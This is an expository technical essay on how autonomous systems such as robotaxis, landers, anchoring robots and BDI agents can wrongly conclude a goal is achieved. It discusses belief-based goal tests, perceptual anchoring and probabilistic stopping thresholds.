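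The car's front bumper hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour, its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its software then had to classify the collision. After a side impact, the car was programmed to pull over and clear the lane. The software relied on where its tracking system had placed the pedestrian just before the impact, but she had been so close that the car's body hid much of her from its laser scanners. The software recorded a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again with the pedestrian underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected while it was pulling over.

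The collision type was a precondition because it determined whether the car should move. Pulling over also requires that nobody is under the car, and the software had no stored fact about that. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car behaved as if it had made the closed-world assumption and concluded from the missing record that nobody was there.

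A much simpler rule stopped the car by slowing it to a halt when a wheel slipped. The trapped pedestrian was holding the car back, which made one wheel spin, but the software hadn't detected the cause. Without this rule, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The technical analysis identified no hardware or software failure, which leaves the design as the problem.

### Repairs

The Mars Polar Lander fault took one line of code to repair. In the software for the 2001 lander, each cycle begins by setting the indicator to false, and only two current touchdown readings can make it true again. This removes the latch, so a false signal from 1,500 metres would be gone by 40 metres, and a real touchdown would still stop the engines in time.

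Cruise's repair changed the car's action. On 7 November 2023, it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying that after some collisions the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Koopman would go further and require remote staff to approve any movement after a car has probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Cruise's stopped cars had already caused friction with the city by blocking traffic and emergency crews, but blocking a lane is much less harmful than moving when the software can't tell whether somebody is trapped.

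ispace announced changes to its software and a wider range of landing simulations, without explaining how the new filter would work. Its next lander probably crashed too, in June 2025. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon* reports that the company's investigations pointed to problems with its speed and an altitude sensor.

The Schiaparelli inquiry board recommended more plausibility checks, although one had already detected the trouble and another would later cause ispace's lander to crash. The safety of such a check depends on whether the assumption behind it can fail during the mission. The simplest check the board proposed rejects any negative altitude. It would have exposed Schiaparelli's error and done no harm on the Moon, because a lander above the ground has a positive altitude whatever the terrain. A riskier proposed check rejects sudden changes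 in altitude, such as a jump from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within one second. It would also have caught the error on Mars, but if engineers set the limit too tightly, it would reject a correct reading when the ground drops away at a crater rim.

A disagreement between two sources also doesn't show which one is wrong. The designers of both spacecraft had decided in advance to suspect the instrument that measured the distance to the ground, but both times that instrument was right. Schiaparelli's software could have used the radar echoes to settle the question, and robots can use a second sensor in the same way. The program also needs a safe action to take once it has found the error. Schiaparelli had no fallback, so Tolker-Nielsen recommends backup modes alongside the new checks. The inquiry board believed that the capsule could have worked out its tilt from the radar and might still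 have landed softly.

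## Keeping a symbol attached to the right object

A robot with the goal on(cup-1, tray) has to identify cup-1 as well as detect whether it is on the tray. A kitchen may contain two red cups, and if the robot mistakes the other one for cup-1, it can correctly detect that the cup in view is on the tray even though the goal is unmet.

Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, gave the first general definition of this task, which they call anchoring. Anchoring a symbol means linking it to the sensor data from the object it names and keeping that link correct over time. The problem is narrower than Harnad's because it covers individual things such as cup-22, but not general words such as "blue", as Coradeschi and Loutfi explain in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*.

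### What an anchor stores

An anchor is a record with three parts, which the program updates as new data arrive. For cup-1 it might contain:

- the symbol cup-1, which the planner uses;
- a percept, meaning a set of measurements that the program takes to come from one object, such as region 27 of the latest image;
- a signature, the best current estimate of the object's properties, such as a hue of 5°, a height of 9 centimetres and a position to the left of the sink.

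The program also needs a record of which measurements count as "red". Coradeschi and Saffiotti's framework stores this as a relation between predicates, measurable attributes and values. The relation includes the triple (red, hue, 5°) but not (red, hue, 120°). Some systems grade the match instead. *Fuzzy matching of visual cues in an unmanned airborne vehicle* (Andersson, Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 1999) scores how well each car seen from a simulated helicopter fits a description such as "small red Mercedes", so that the program can rank several candidates.

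Three operations maintain the anchor:

1. **Find** takes a symbol and a description, looks for a percept that matches, and creates the anchor. The robot needs this before it can carry out pick(cup-1), because the gripper requires a position and the symbol doesn't contain one.
2. **Track** updates the anchor from each new image while the object stays in view.
3. **Reacquire** restores the link after the object has been out of sight, by looking for a percept that matches the stored signature. This is still an active research problem. *REMIND* (2026) describes a system for recognising indoor objects that have been missing for hundreds of video frames.

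The program also has to delete anchors at some point. In a system that Coradeschi and Loutfi describe, an anchor loses "life" whenever the robot expects to see the object and doesn't, and the program deletes the anchor when its life runs out. Until then, the anchor preserves facts that the robot can't currently observe. Their example is a patrol robot with an electronic nose, which sniffs a garbage can once and stores the smell while its camera keeps updating the can's position. If the program moves the anchor to the wrong object, it also applies these stored facts to that object.

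### Partial matches and "a red cup"

Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2001), in *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action*, added partial matching and indefinite references to the framework. A match is complete if the robot has observed every property in the description and all of them fit the object. It is partial if the properties observed so far fit but others remain unobserved, as when the robot is looking for a gas bottle with a yellow mark and sees only one side of a bottle. Any object that fits the description can match an indefinite reference such as "a red cup", but only one object can match a definite reference such as "the cup I used before". Reacquiring always involves a definite reference.

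Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues, in *Have another look*, combined these distinctions to classify what can happen when a robot tries to anchor a symbol:

| Candidates in view | "A red cup" | "The red cup I used before" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Search elsewhere | Search elsewhere |
| Partial matches only | Look from other angles | Look from other angles |
| One complete match | Take it | Take it |
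| One complete match and some partial ones | Take the complete match | Take the complete match, or first rule out the others |
| Several complete matches | Take any of them | Looking again can't help, and the description needs more detail |

When more looking could help, the robot pauses its main plan and makes a second plan to identify the object. Suppose it is looking for b1, a green gas bottle with a mark, and it sees two green bottles but can't see a mark on either. The program generates three hypotheses: only the first bottle has the mark, only the second has it, or neither does. It gives the first two a possibility of 1.0 and the third 0.5. (Degrees of possibility, unlike probabilities, needn't sum to one.) The planner then produces a branching plan in which the robot drives to a viewpoint, looks, and chooses its next move based on what it sees. The robot may attach b1 to a bottle only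 when no other hypothesis is left, and then the main plan resumes.

Broxvall and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot with a camera, in a room with one or two gas bottles. The robot found a hidden bottle. It drove around a red bottle until it saw the mark. It also left the room, came back, and identified which of two bottles was marked, even when the researchers had moved them while it was away. They report no failed runs but don't give the number of trials, so the tests demonstrate the method without measuring its reliability. A follow-up, *Recovery Planning for Ambiguous Cases in Perceptual Anchoring* (Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues, 2005), added an electronic nose.

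In the last scenario, the two bottles were identical. The robot anchored the symbol b1 to one, left, and returned with so much error in its estimate of its own position that it couldn't tell which bottle was b1. The planner sent it to a fixed spot to correct this estimate. The robot then chose the right bottle by location, which worked because the bottles hadn't moved.

### Two identical cups

Imagine two identical red cups with lids, standing 30 centimetres apart beside a sink. The left one contains decaffeinated coffee for a patient, and the right one contains ordinary coffee. An operator points to the left cup, the program anchors it as cup-1, and the robot receives the goal on(cup-1, tray). While the robot is away fetching the tray, somebody lifts both cups to wipe the counter and puts them back the other way round. The robot returns and works through its checks:

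1. Does a percept match the signature of cup-1? Yes, there is a red cup of the right height in the right place.
2. Is there another complete match? No, because the second cup is 30 centimetres from where cup-1 should be.
3. After the grasp, is the robot holding a cup? Yes.
4. After the release, is that cup on the tray? Yes.

The program stores on(cup-1, tray), and the robot stops with the wrong coffee on the tray. This is a false success because cup-1 is linked to the wrong cup. The predicate has a suitable name, sensing decided its truth value, and the detector was right about the cup in view. Broxvall and colleagues' classification treats a single complete match as the ideal case, so this match would not trigger a recovery plan. More accurate positioning doesn't help either. A robot unsure of its own position might have detected that it couldn't tell the cups apart.

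Newer trackers can make the same mistake. *OCC4M* (2026), a memory system for robot manipulation, matches each detected object to a stored track of the same class if the object is within 12 centimetres of the track's predicted position. A track without a match keeps its last detected position. With the cups 30 centimetres apart, the system would match each cup to the other's track after the swap.

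The rule that failed is that objects stay where they are unless somebody moves them. *Improving Object Permanence using Agent Actions and Reasoning* (2021) builds this rule into an anchoring program, and people rely on it too. Santore and Shapiro (2004), in *Identifying Perceptually Indistinguishable Objects*, asked people to count identical glasses in a virtual suite of rooms. The participants told the glasses apart by location, and one explained that this was safe because "there was nobody else in there". Santore and Shapiro therefore let their algorithm identify a movable object by its location only if the agent knows of nobody nearby who could have moved it. A robot with this restriction would have distrusted the position of cup-1 as soon as it knew that somebody was in the kitchen. When they published the algorithm, they had implemented it only for objects that can't move.

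People also make the robot's mistake. One participant was following a robot guide that had turned into a room on the left of a corridor. When an identical robot came out of a room on the right, the participant took it for the guide and asked, "How did he come up that way?"

Watching the cups continuously would solve the problem, and some recent benchmarks test whether robots can do this. In *RoboMME* (2026), containers change places in full view before the robot picks the one that hides a particular cube. *Non-Markovian Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Keyframe Chaining* (2026) describes a similar task with three identical red cubes, and its simulator checks the hidden ID number of the cube the robot lifts. A detector that only checked whether the robot had lifted a red cube would accept any of the three. But these tasks measure memory, which can't help a robot that was out of the room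 when the objects moved.

The program could ask a vision-language model to compare the cups before and after. *Learning to Compose* (2026) includes such a check before grasping, which the program can skip if it has already confirmed the object and nothing has changed since. The model compares the original object with the current candidate and answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether they are the same one. The prompt instructs it not to rely on similar appearance alone and to use nearby objects that haven't moved as context. After a hidden swap, this context would favour the wrong answer, since the sink is still to the right of a red cup. ViPlan adds bounding-box labels to duplicate objects, which distinguish two cups within an image, but the program must still decide which cup gets which label.

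A property that differs between the cups, such as a sticker or a smell, is more promising if the program recorded it before the swap. The robot also needs a reason to check. *Which Objects Stay?* (2026) presents a map that estimates the probability that each object will still be in its place at the robot's next visit. A low estimate for cups could prompt the robot to look for the sticker or ask the operator.

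### Using knowledge to repair anchors

Most anchoring errors leave more evidence than a hidden swap does. Mininger and Laird (2019), in *Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture*, built an agent that keeps two sets of anchors, one from its tracker and one that it uses for planning. When the sets disagree, the agent works out whether the world has changed or the tracker has made one of five errors:

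| Error | Typical cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| False anchor | Sensor noise looks like an object | Wait one second before accepting a new object |
| Missing anchor | One block hides another | Keep the hidden block's anchor |
| Misidentified anchor | The tracker gives a known block a new name | Restore the old name if the two volumes overlap by more than half |
| Merged anchor | Two stacked blocks of the same colour look like one | Keep both if one lies inside the volume of the other |
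| Fragmented anchor | One block looks like several | Join the pieces |

The agent uses its knowledge about objects to limit these repairs. Milk in a refrigerator looks like a fragment of the refrigerator, so to avoid merging the two, the agent doesn't join objects if one is a container. A missing anchor can also keep an agent from recognizing that it has achieved a goal. If it loses sight of the bottom block in a stack, it can't confirm a goal that includes that block.

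The test used a robot arm and six foam blocks with simulated weights and temperatures, which the robot could learn only by placing each block on a marked region. It had to find, say, the lightest block and put it in a goal region. After five random moves, it received the same request again. If it had kept track of every block, it needed only one move, but for any block it had lost, it had to measure again. Mininger and Laird counted the moves for this second request and treated 30 without success as a failure. They compared four versions of the agent on four layouts, averaging over four runs each:

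- The agent that relied on the tracker alone always failed, even when no block hid another. The arm blocked the camera during each move, and the tracker lost the block.
- Telling the tracker where the arm had put each block was enough for the easiest layout, but the agent struggled once it had to stack blocks.
- An agent that also remembered hidden objects completed the task in all four layouts, with more difficulty when blocks merged in the image or only one stack was visible.
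- The full agent did well everywhere. It also spent less time processing updates than the simplest one, 331 milliseconds per arm movement against 410.

The study ran each condition only four times and counted moves rather than anchoring errors. Still, the gap between constant failure and near-perfect performance is large, and the camera and tracker were the same throughout.

Mininger and Laird acknowledge that their agent can't detect when the tracker swaps the names of two blocks. Under its rules, the agent would conclude that both blocks had moved and update their positions. Each recorded weight would then be attached to the wrong block, and the agent could deliver the wrong block without measuring again.

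### Goals about objects that the robot hasn't seen

A person may ask for a heavy green can without knowing whether there is one. Kaelbling, LaGrassa and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Specifying and achieving goals in open uncertain robot-manipulation domains*, write the goal of having one on the desk as

∃o. B(Den(λx. Can(x) ∧ Green(x) ∧ Heavy(x), o), 0.9) ∧ B(On(o, desk), 0.9).

Here Den(e, o) means that object o fits the description e, and B(φ, p) means that the robot gives φ a probability of at least p. The formula requires an object that the robot believes with at least 90% confidence to be a heavy green can, and with at least 90% confidence to be on the desk. The program multiplies the probabilities of the separate properties as if they were independent. Three properties at 0.95 each give 0.86, which is below the threshold, so each needs to be about 0.965.

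Before the robot can pick up an object it knows only by description, it needs what philosophers call a rigid designator, a name that always refers to the same thing. Internal labels such as o2 serve this purpose. The planner can obtain one by examining an object the robot already knows about or by searching a region where a suitable object might be.

In Kaelbling and colleagues' worked example, the robot needs a heavy green can, where "heavy" means at least 400 grams. It knows of one green can, o2, but not its weight, so the planner has it move a box out of the way and lift the can, which weighs 100 grams. No other known object is likely to fit the description, so the robot searches another region and finds a second green can, which it labels o4. It lifts o4, measures 500 grams and puts it on the desk. In the simpler physical tests, a two-armed PR2 robot had to move the heavier of two oil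 bottles, one mostly full and one mostly empty, to another table. In the run that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, it lifted the light bottle first and then switched to the heavy one. They repeated the test with the bottles in different positions but report no success rate. Their program handles only indefinite descriptions, so it could look for "a heavy can" but not for "the can I gave you yesterday".

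A symbol can enter a program's store of facts long before the robot has seen the object. ROSPlan requires this, because it can't make a plan until its knowledge base contains every symbol in the problem. Escudero-Rodrigo and Alquezar point out in *Considering the Anchoring Problem in Robotic Intelligent Bin Picking* that such a symbol is not yet anchored. Their system, which builds on ROSPlan, creates the anchor only when an action such as searching for the object runs. If the object turns out to have an unexpected colour, the system corrects its facts and plans again.

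Two symbols may also turn out to name one object. Shapiro and Ismail (2003) describe a robot called Cassie in *Anchoring in a grounded layered architecture with integrated reasoning*. When told to find a green thing, Cassie creates a new symbol for something whose only property is being green. It then finds Robbie, a green robot for which it already has a symbol, and records that both symbols refer to the same object. Until Cassie records this, a fact stored under one symbol is missing from the other, and under the closed-world assumption a goal test that uses the wrong symbol would return false even though the goal has been achieved.

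## Agents that test goals against their beliefs

A robot that has attached the symbol "parcel" to the right box still has to decide whether it has delivered that box. BDI agents decide this from their belief base, a set of logical formulas. To say that an agent believes a condition means only that the condition follows logically from those formulas. In the theory behind these agents, and in most of the languages for programming them, a goal is finished when the agent believes that it holds.

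### The persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, gave the standard account of when an agent may drop a goal. Their central idea is the persistent goal, which Creel (2005), in the thesis *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates in three clauses. In these, LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point, □¬p means that p will never be true, and BEFORE(a, b) means that b can't become true unless a has become true first. Agent x has p as a persistent goal if all three clauses hold. Here p is delivered(parcel):

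| Clause | Meaning | Where belief stands in for truth |
|---|---|---|
| GOAL(x, LATER p) | The agent has chosen that the parcel will be delivered later | Nowhere, because the clause concerns only the agent's choice |
| BEL(x, ¬p) | The agent believes that the parcel hasn't been delivered yet | The parcel may already be on the desk |
| BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)) | The agent keeps the goal until it believes either that the parcel has been delivered or that it never will be | Twice: the parcel may still be in the van, or delivery may still be possible |

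The condition p never appears outside BEL or GOAL, so an agent whose beliefs and choices ran the same course would satisfy the definition even if the parcel had stayed in the van. In *On Acting Together*, published the same year, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) wrote that their agents have neither complete nor correct beliefs and that the agents' actions can fail. They also let an agent drop a goal when it believes that its reason for having the goal no longer applies, for instance because the recipient has left the company.

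Cohen and Levesque need a premise about accuracy to connect a persistent goal to the world. They call an agent competent about p if p is true whenever the agent believes it, which rules out false success. They prove that if an agent has p as a persistent goal, is always competent about p, and drops the goal without first concluding that p is impossible (□¬p), then p becomes true at some point. The third clause of the definition of a persistent goal requires the agent to believe either p or □¬p before it drops the goal. The premises exclude belief in □¬p, so the agent must have believed p, and because it is competent, p was true.

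This argument doesn't require the agent to act. As Creel recounts, the computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out that he could adopt the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl be on top of Mount Everest, never decide that this was impossible, and never be mistaken about it. It would then follow that Kohl reaches the summit, even though neither man had tried to get him there. In a paper also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) repaired the theory by assuming that a committed agent can't put off forming a plan forever. Their version still depends on competence, now applied to the agent's belief that its current action will bring about p.

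Cohen and Levesque also assume that an agent is always right about which basic actions it has performed. A robot violates this assumption if its program counts "drop" as done once it has sent the command, but the object sticks to the gripper.

Working in a team can add a further check on an agent's belief that a goal has been achieved. Levesque and colleagues describe a driver, A, who leads another driver, B, until B knows the way home. If B privately concludes that the goal has been achieved, B can't simply pull over. B must now commit to making the achievement mutually believed, for example by signalling. Levesque and colleagues think this explains why contracts normally have concrete deliverables, since each party must be prepared to show the other that it has done its part. A delivery robot built on this theory would have to notify the recipient, who could look at the desk. But the theory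 assumes that the team can always arrive at the correct mutual belief, so it doesn't cover a recipient who believes the robot without looking.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguished three types of agent by how long they keep their intentions. All three drop an intention once they believe they have achieved it. A blindly committed agent drops it for no other reason. A single-minded agent also drops it when it no longer believes that success is possible, and an open-minded agent also drops it when it no longer has the goal.

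### How the GOAL language removes a goal

The programming language GOAL builds blind commitment into its rules. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, define an agent's mental state as a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩, where Σ is the belief base and Γ is the goal base. Both are sets of logical formulas. Writing Σ ⊨ φ for "φ follows from Σ", the main definitions are:

- The agent believes φ, written Bφ, if Σ ⊨ φ.
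- The agent has the goal ψ, written Gψ, if ψ ∈ Γ.
- Σ must be consistent, and so must each goal in Γ. Two goals may conflict with each other, such as being at home and being at the movies, because the agent can achieve them at different times.
- No goal in Γ may follow from Σ, so Bφ implies ¬Gφ.
- If a goal in Γ implies another consistent formula that the agent doesn't yet believe, that formula is in Γ too.

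Each action a comes with a belief update T, and T(a, Σ) is the belief base after the action. The new mental state is

⟨T(a, Σ), Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : T(a, Σ) ⊨ ψ}⟩.

The program first updates the beliefs and then removes every goal that follows from them. A programmer can also remove a goal with a special action called drop, but otherwise a goal stays until the agent believes it has been achieved. The function T takes only an action and a belief base as arguments. If the programmer has specified that an action adds a belief, the action adds it whether or not anything happened outside the program. Later versions of GOAL let programmers write rules that update beliefs from percepts, the information an agent receives from its sensors.

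These rules determine what happens after a mistake. If an agent has the single goal delivered(parcel-1) and wrongly comes to believe it, the goal disappears from Γ. If a percept later corrects the belief, the goal doesn't come back unless another rule adopts it again. If the goal is instead delivered(parcel-1) ∧ delivered(parcel-2), and the agent is wrong only about the first parcel, the conjunction stays in Γ because the second parcel is still outstanding. Once the agent corrects its belief, delivering the first parcel becomes a goal again. De Boer and colleagues compare this to a maintenance goal, which an agent keeps even while the condition holds. Here, however, the agent drops the conjunction once it believes both parts at the same time.

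A wrong belief can also prevent an agent from adopting a goal, because a GOAL agent can't adopt a goal that it believes is already achieved. If the belief delivered(parcel) is left over from yesterday, today's request to deliver a parcel has no effect. The second clause of the persistent goal causes the same problem in the theory, and Singh objected that an agent could never intend to repeat an action it had just performed. Creel and colleagues answer that each repetition should aim at a different outcome. For example, a lumberjack's second chop is meant to make a deeper cut than the first. A programmer can apply the same idea by giving each parcel its own name.

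De Boer and colleagues' example program is a shopping agent whose user wants two books, one by Daniel Dennett and one by Michael Bratman. It can go to a website, search for a book, put the book in a cart and pay. The agent can pay if it believes that it is on the cart page and that one of the books is in the cart. The program specifies that after paying, the agent believes it has bought the book. The agent forms this belief without checking for a receipt or confirmation page, so bought(book) is an ungrounded predicate. Another rule prevents any later action from removing the belief.

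They then prove the agent correct in seven steps. What they prove is that an agent that starts on its user's home page, with the goal of buying both books and neither in its cart, will eventually reach

B(bought(T) ∧ bought(I)),

where T and I stand for the two titles. They describe this result as "buying (or believing to have bought) these books". The proof is valid, and it would remain valid if the bank declined the user's card.

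### Goals to do and goals to be

De Boer and colleagues designed GOAL because goals in earlier agent languages were sequences of actions to carry out, not descriptions of a state that should hold. De Boer and colleagues call the first kind a goal-to-do and the second a goal-to-be. For example, delivering a parcel by driving to the desk and opening the gripper is a goal-to-do, while delivered(parcel) is a goal-to-be. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, by Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, treats these as two aspects of one goal, which has a description of the state sought and a set of plans for reaching it.

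AgentSpeak, a language Rao published in 1996, treats goals procedurally. When an AgentSpeak program posts the goal !delivered(parcel), the agent looks for a plan written for that goal and runs it. The goal succeeds when the plan's last step finishes, and fails if any step fails. The agent doesn't check whether delivered(parcel) is in its belief base at the end. AgentSpeak calls these achievement goals, although one can succeed without the agent believing that it has been achieved.

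Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak, works the same way by default, but programmers can add the missing check. *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, by Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, shows how to do this with ordinary AgentSpeak plans. In the basic pattern, each plan for a goal ends by checking that the condition is in the belief base, and fails if it isn't. Another plan ends the goal as soon as the agent acquires the belief, even if the original plan is unfinished.

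CAN, a language that Winikoff and colleagues introduced, has this test built in. A goal takes the form Goal(φs, P, φf), where φs is the success condition, P is a program for achieving it and φf is the failure condition. The agent drops the goal as achieved when it believes φs and as failed when it believes φf. If P ends and the agent believes neither, it tries again. 2APL, another BDI language, keeps a goal base like GOAL's and removes a goal once it follows from the agent's beliefs.

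| Language | A goal succeeds when | If the plan ends without the agent believing the condition |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak, and Jason by default | The plan has finished | The goal has still succeeded |
| Jason with the basic pattern | The agent believes the condition | The goal fails, and other plans can retry it |
| CAN | The agent believes φs | The agent tries again, unless it believes φf |
| 2APL | The agent believes the condition | The goal stays, and the agent can make another plan |
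| GOAL | The agent believes the condition | There are no multi-step plans, and the agent selects another action |

Other variations exist, and by 2008 there were enough that van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff proposed a unifying framework in *Goals in Agent Systems*.

Testing for a state has two advantages. If a colleague takes the parcel from the robot and puts it on the desk, an agent that tests for delivered(parcel) can stop early, whereas a default AgentSpeak agent carries on with its plan. If the plan ends without the desired result, the agent that tests can try again. Both advantages depend on where the belief comes from. If a programmer writes a plan whose second-to-last step adds delivered(parcel) to the belief base and whose last step checks for it, the check always passes, and the goal succeeds whenever the plan reaches its end, as in plain AgentSpeak.

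### One delivery, two programs

Suppose a robot has the goal delivered(parcel), meaning that the parcel is on the recipient's desk. Either of two programs could control it, and both use the same rules. When the robot is holding the parcel, it drives to the desk if it isn't there and issues the drop action if it is. Both programs remove the goal when they believe delivered(parcel). The first program gets this belief from a camera above the desk, which sends a percept when it detects the parcel there. The second adds the belief itself immediately after issuing the drop action. Now suppose that tape holds the parcel to the gripper the first time the gripper opens.

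| Cycle | Belief from a percept | Belief written by the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot is in the corridor with the parcel. It drives to the desk. | The same |
| 2 | The robot issues the drop action, and the tape holds the parcel. The goal stays. | The robot issues the drop action, and the tape holds the parcel. The program adds delivered(parcel) and removes the goal. |
| 3 | The camera detects no parcel on the desk. The robot issues the drop action again, and the parcel comes loose. | The parcel is still in the gripper. With no goal left, the robot does nothing. |
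| 4 | The camera detects the parcel. The program adds delivered(parcel) and removes the goal. | The parcel is still in the gripper. |

The second robot stops with the parcel in its gripper, although it has the same goal formula, goal test and logic as the first. The two programs differ only in what is allowed to add delivered(parcel) to the robot's beliefs.

A touch sensor in the gripper wouldn't necessarily help the second robot. In cycle 3, the sensor would report that the robot is holding something, and the belief base would then contain both holding(parcel) and delivered(parcel). The two are inconsistent only if a programmer has added a rule that a delivered parcel can't be in the gripper. Even with such a rule, the program would have to choose which belief to remove, and under GOAL's semantics the goal would already have been dropped.

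Jason gives programmers a simple way to prevent this fault. It labels each belief with its source, which may be a percept, another agent or the agent's own program. A goal test can require delivered(parcel) with the label for percepts, which the second program's belief would not satisfy. By default, the agent discards a belief from a percept when the percept stops arriving, but keeps beliefs written by the program until the program deletes them.

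The first robot can also make mistakes. If someone leaves a similar parcel on the desk, the camera may detect that one and the robot will stop too early. If a lamp blocks the camera's view, the robot drops the parcel but never detects that it succeeded. Its gripper is then empty, neither rule applies, and it waits at the desk with an unfinished goal. A developer could replace the camera's hand-written detector with a vision-language model without changing the agent program. The rates of these errors would change, but the program would treat the new detector's output the same way.

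### Proving what an agent will decide

BDI programs are attractive for safety-critical work partly because people can prove properties of them. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) applies model checking to agents for urban search and rescue, satellites and adaptive cruise control. A model checker explores every possible execution of a program and tests a logical property on each. In all three applications, a BDI agent makes the high-level decisions and a separate control system handles continuous movement.

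Dennis and colleagues prove □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, rather than □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Similarly, they replace ◇good, which means that something good eventually happens, with ◇B good. The guarantee is that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They state that such guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its external effects. In a case like Cruise's robotaxi, a car that wrongly believes that nobody is underneath it can satisfy □B¬bad while violating □¬bad.

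They have several reasons for the separation. The agent has a finite number of choices, but their effects in the world are typically infinite. Any model of the whole environment also contains simplifications, which can be so deep in the code that even the modellers forget them. The agent also often replaces a human pilot or operator working with a control system that engineers already trust. In that case, the main question is whether it would make the same decisions as the human, given the same information from its sensors.

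To avoid assumptions about the world, Dennis and colleagues have the model checker try every combination of percepts the agent can receive. Suppose each of the two delivery robots starts at the desk holding the parcel, and an engineer tries to prove ◇B delivered(parcel). The first program fails because in one of the combinations the camera never detects the parcel. The second program passes, even though it leaves the parcel in the gripper, because it adds the belief whatever its sensors detect.

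The next step in the method corrects this. Once the model checker has established a property of the agent, engineers add hypotheses about the environment and results about the control system, written as explicit logical statements, and deduce further properties. For both delivery programs, a model checker can prove that the robot stops only if it believes that it has delivered the parcel:

□(stopped → B delivered(parcel)).

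To conclude that a stopped robot has really delivered the parcel, □(stopped → delivered(parcel)), an engineer has to add

□(B delivered(parcel) → delivered(parcel)).

This is the same condition as Cohen and Levesque's competence. In the first program, it rests on the claim that the camera reports the parcel only when the parcel is on the desk. In the second, it rests on the claim that the drop action always puts the parcel there. The second claim fails when the gripper sticks, and the method's main merit is that someone has to write the claim down. Proving that the robot will eventually stop requires a different assumption, that the camera will eventually detect a delivered parcel.

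Hypotheses of this form allow no exceptions. An engineer might defend one for a simple switch under good conditions, but it is false for a learned detector that is sometimes wrong, such as the judges of robot success in FailBench. With such a detector, the proof about the agent's decisions still holds because it covers every possible percept, but the conclusion about the parcel no longer follows, and an engineer can at most give a probability that it is true.

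Other researchers prove claims about the state of the world directly. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, ask what BDI agents can achieve with a given set of plans, even against opponents. In their example, two players compete to bring gold from location C to a depot at B. The first player wins if it and the gold are at B, and the model specifies whether this is true in every state. With plans for moving, collecting and depositing, the first player has a winning strategy. If it lacks the collecting plans, the opponent may win.

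In this model, success depends on the state of the modelled world. The model does not include the agent's beliefs. A plan is usable when its precondition is true in the current state, so an agent can't mistake an empty depot for a full one. The model is useful for finding out whether a set of plans is sufficient, but it applies to a real robot only if something guarantees that the robot's beliefs match its surroundings.

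### What else could an agent test?

A defender of the BDI approach can reply that every agent tests only its beliefs. A human courier also leaves when she believes that she has delivered the parcel, and she is sometimes wrong. Adding another sensor doesn't change this, because the sensor's report has to become a belief before the agent can use it. An agent told to stop only when the parcel is *really* on the desk would have no way to follow the instruction. Retrying also depends on what the agent believes. Creel and colleagues show that an agent in their theory keeps its commitment after a failed attempt, but they assume that the agent knows the attempt has failed.

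This reply correctly answers the complaint that Cohen and Levesque should have written p instead of BEL(x, p), since no program could implement the version with p. But it applies equally to both delivery robots, so it can't explain why only one of them left the parcel on the desk. The courier's belief depends on where the parcel is, because she would have noticed if it had stuck to her glove. The first robot's belief depends on the parcel's location in the same way, through the camera. The second robot would have formed its belief wherever the parcel was.

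The reply also doesn't specify how much evidence a belief should require. In the languages described here, once a program has turned a detector's output of 0.8 into a belief, the goal test treats it the same as a belief with a probability of 0.999, even though the robot might need only a few seconds to check the desk again.

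## Goals stated as probabilities

An agent can treat 0.8 and 0.999 differently if it keeps the probability instead of rounding it. Its belief state b gives each possible state s a probability b(s), and its goal becomes "in(apple, bowl) holds with probability at least θ", where a designer chooses θ. To test the goal, the program adds up the probabilities of all the states in which the goal holds:

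b(G) = Σ b(s), over every state s with G ⊆ s.

The agent stops when b(G), the probability it assigns to the goal G being true, is at least a threshold θ. Researchers call planning toward this condition belief-space planning, because each action leads from one belief to another. Looking doesn't change the table but can change the belief a great deal, so a planner can treat it as an action, like picking or placing.

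### Updating a belief

After the agent performs an action a and receives an observation o, its new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over all earlier states s. The sum moves probability between states according to a model of what the action does, and the factor in front of it favours states in which the observation was likely. The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to one.

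Odds, p/(1 − p), make the calculation easier for a single condition. Suppose the robot has released the apple over the bowl and gives in(apple, bowl) a probability of 0.8, which is odds of 4. Its detector returns "true" in 80% of cases where the apple is in the bowl and in 10% of cases where it isn't. A "true" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, raising them to 32, a probability of 0.97. A "false" multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, lowering them to 0.89, a probability of 0.47. With θ at 0.95, the robot stops after a "true" and carries on after a "false". It can't stop before using the detector, because 0.8 is below θ.

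The threshold θ is useful because it has a definite meaning. If the agent's beliefs are calibrated, so that conditions it believes with probability 0.95 hold 95% of the time, then with θ at 0.95 at most about one stop in 20 is a false success. A designer can raise θ where a false success would be serious, though the agent then needs more observations before it stops. Raising θ doesn't fix a mislabeled predicate, because a robot can be 99% sure that an apple is in a bowl when the apple is sitting on top of the bowl, which is upside down.

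### Looking as an action

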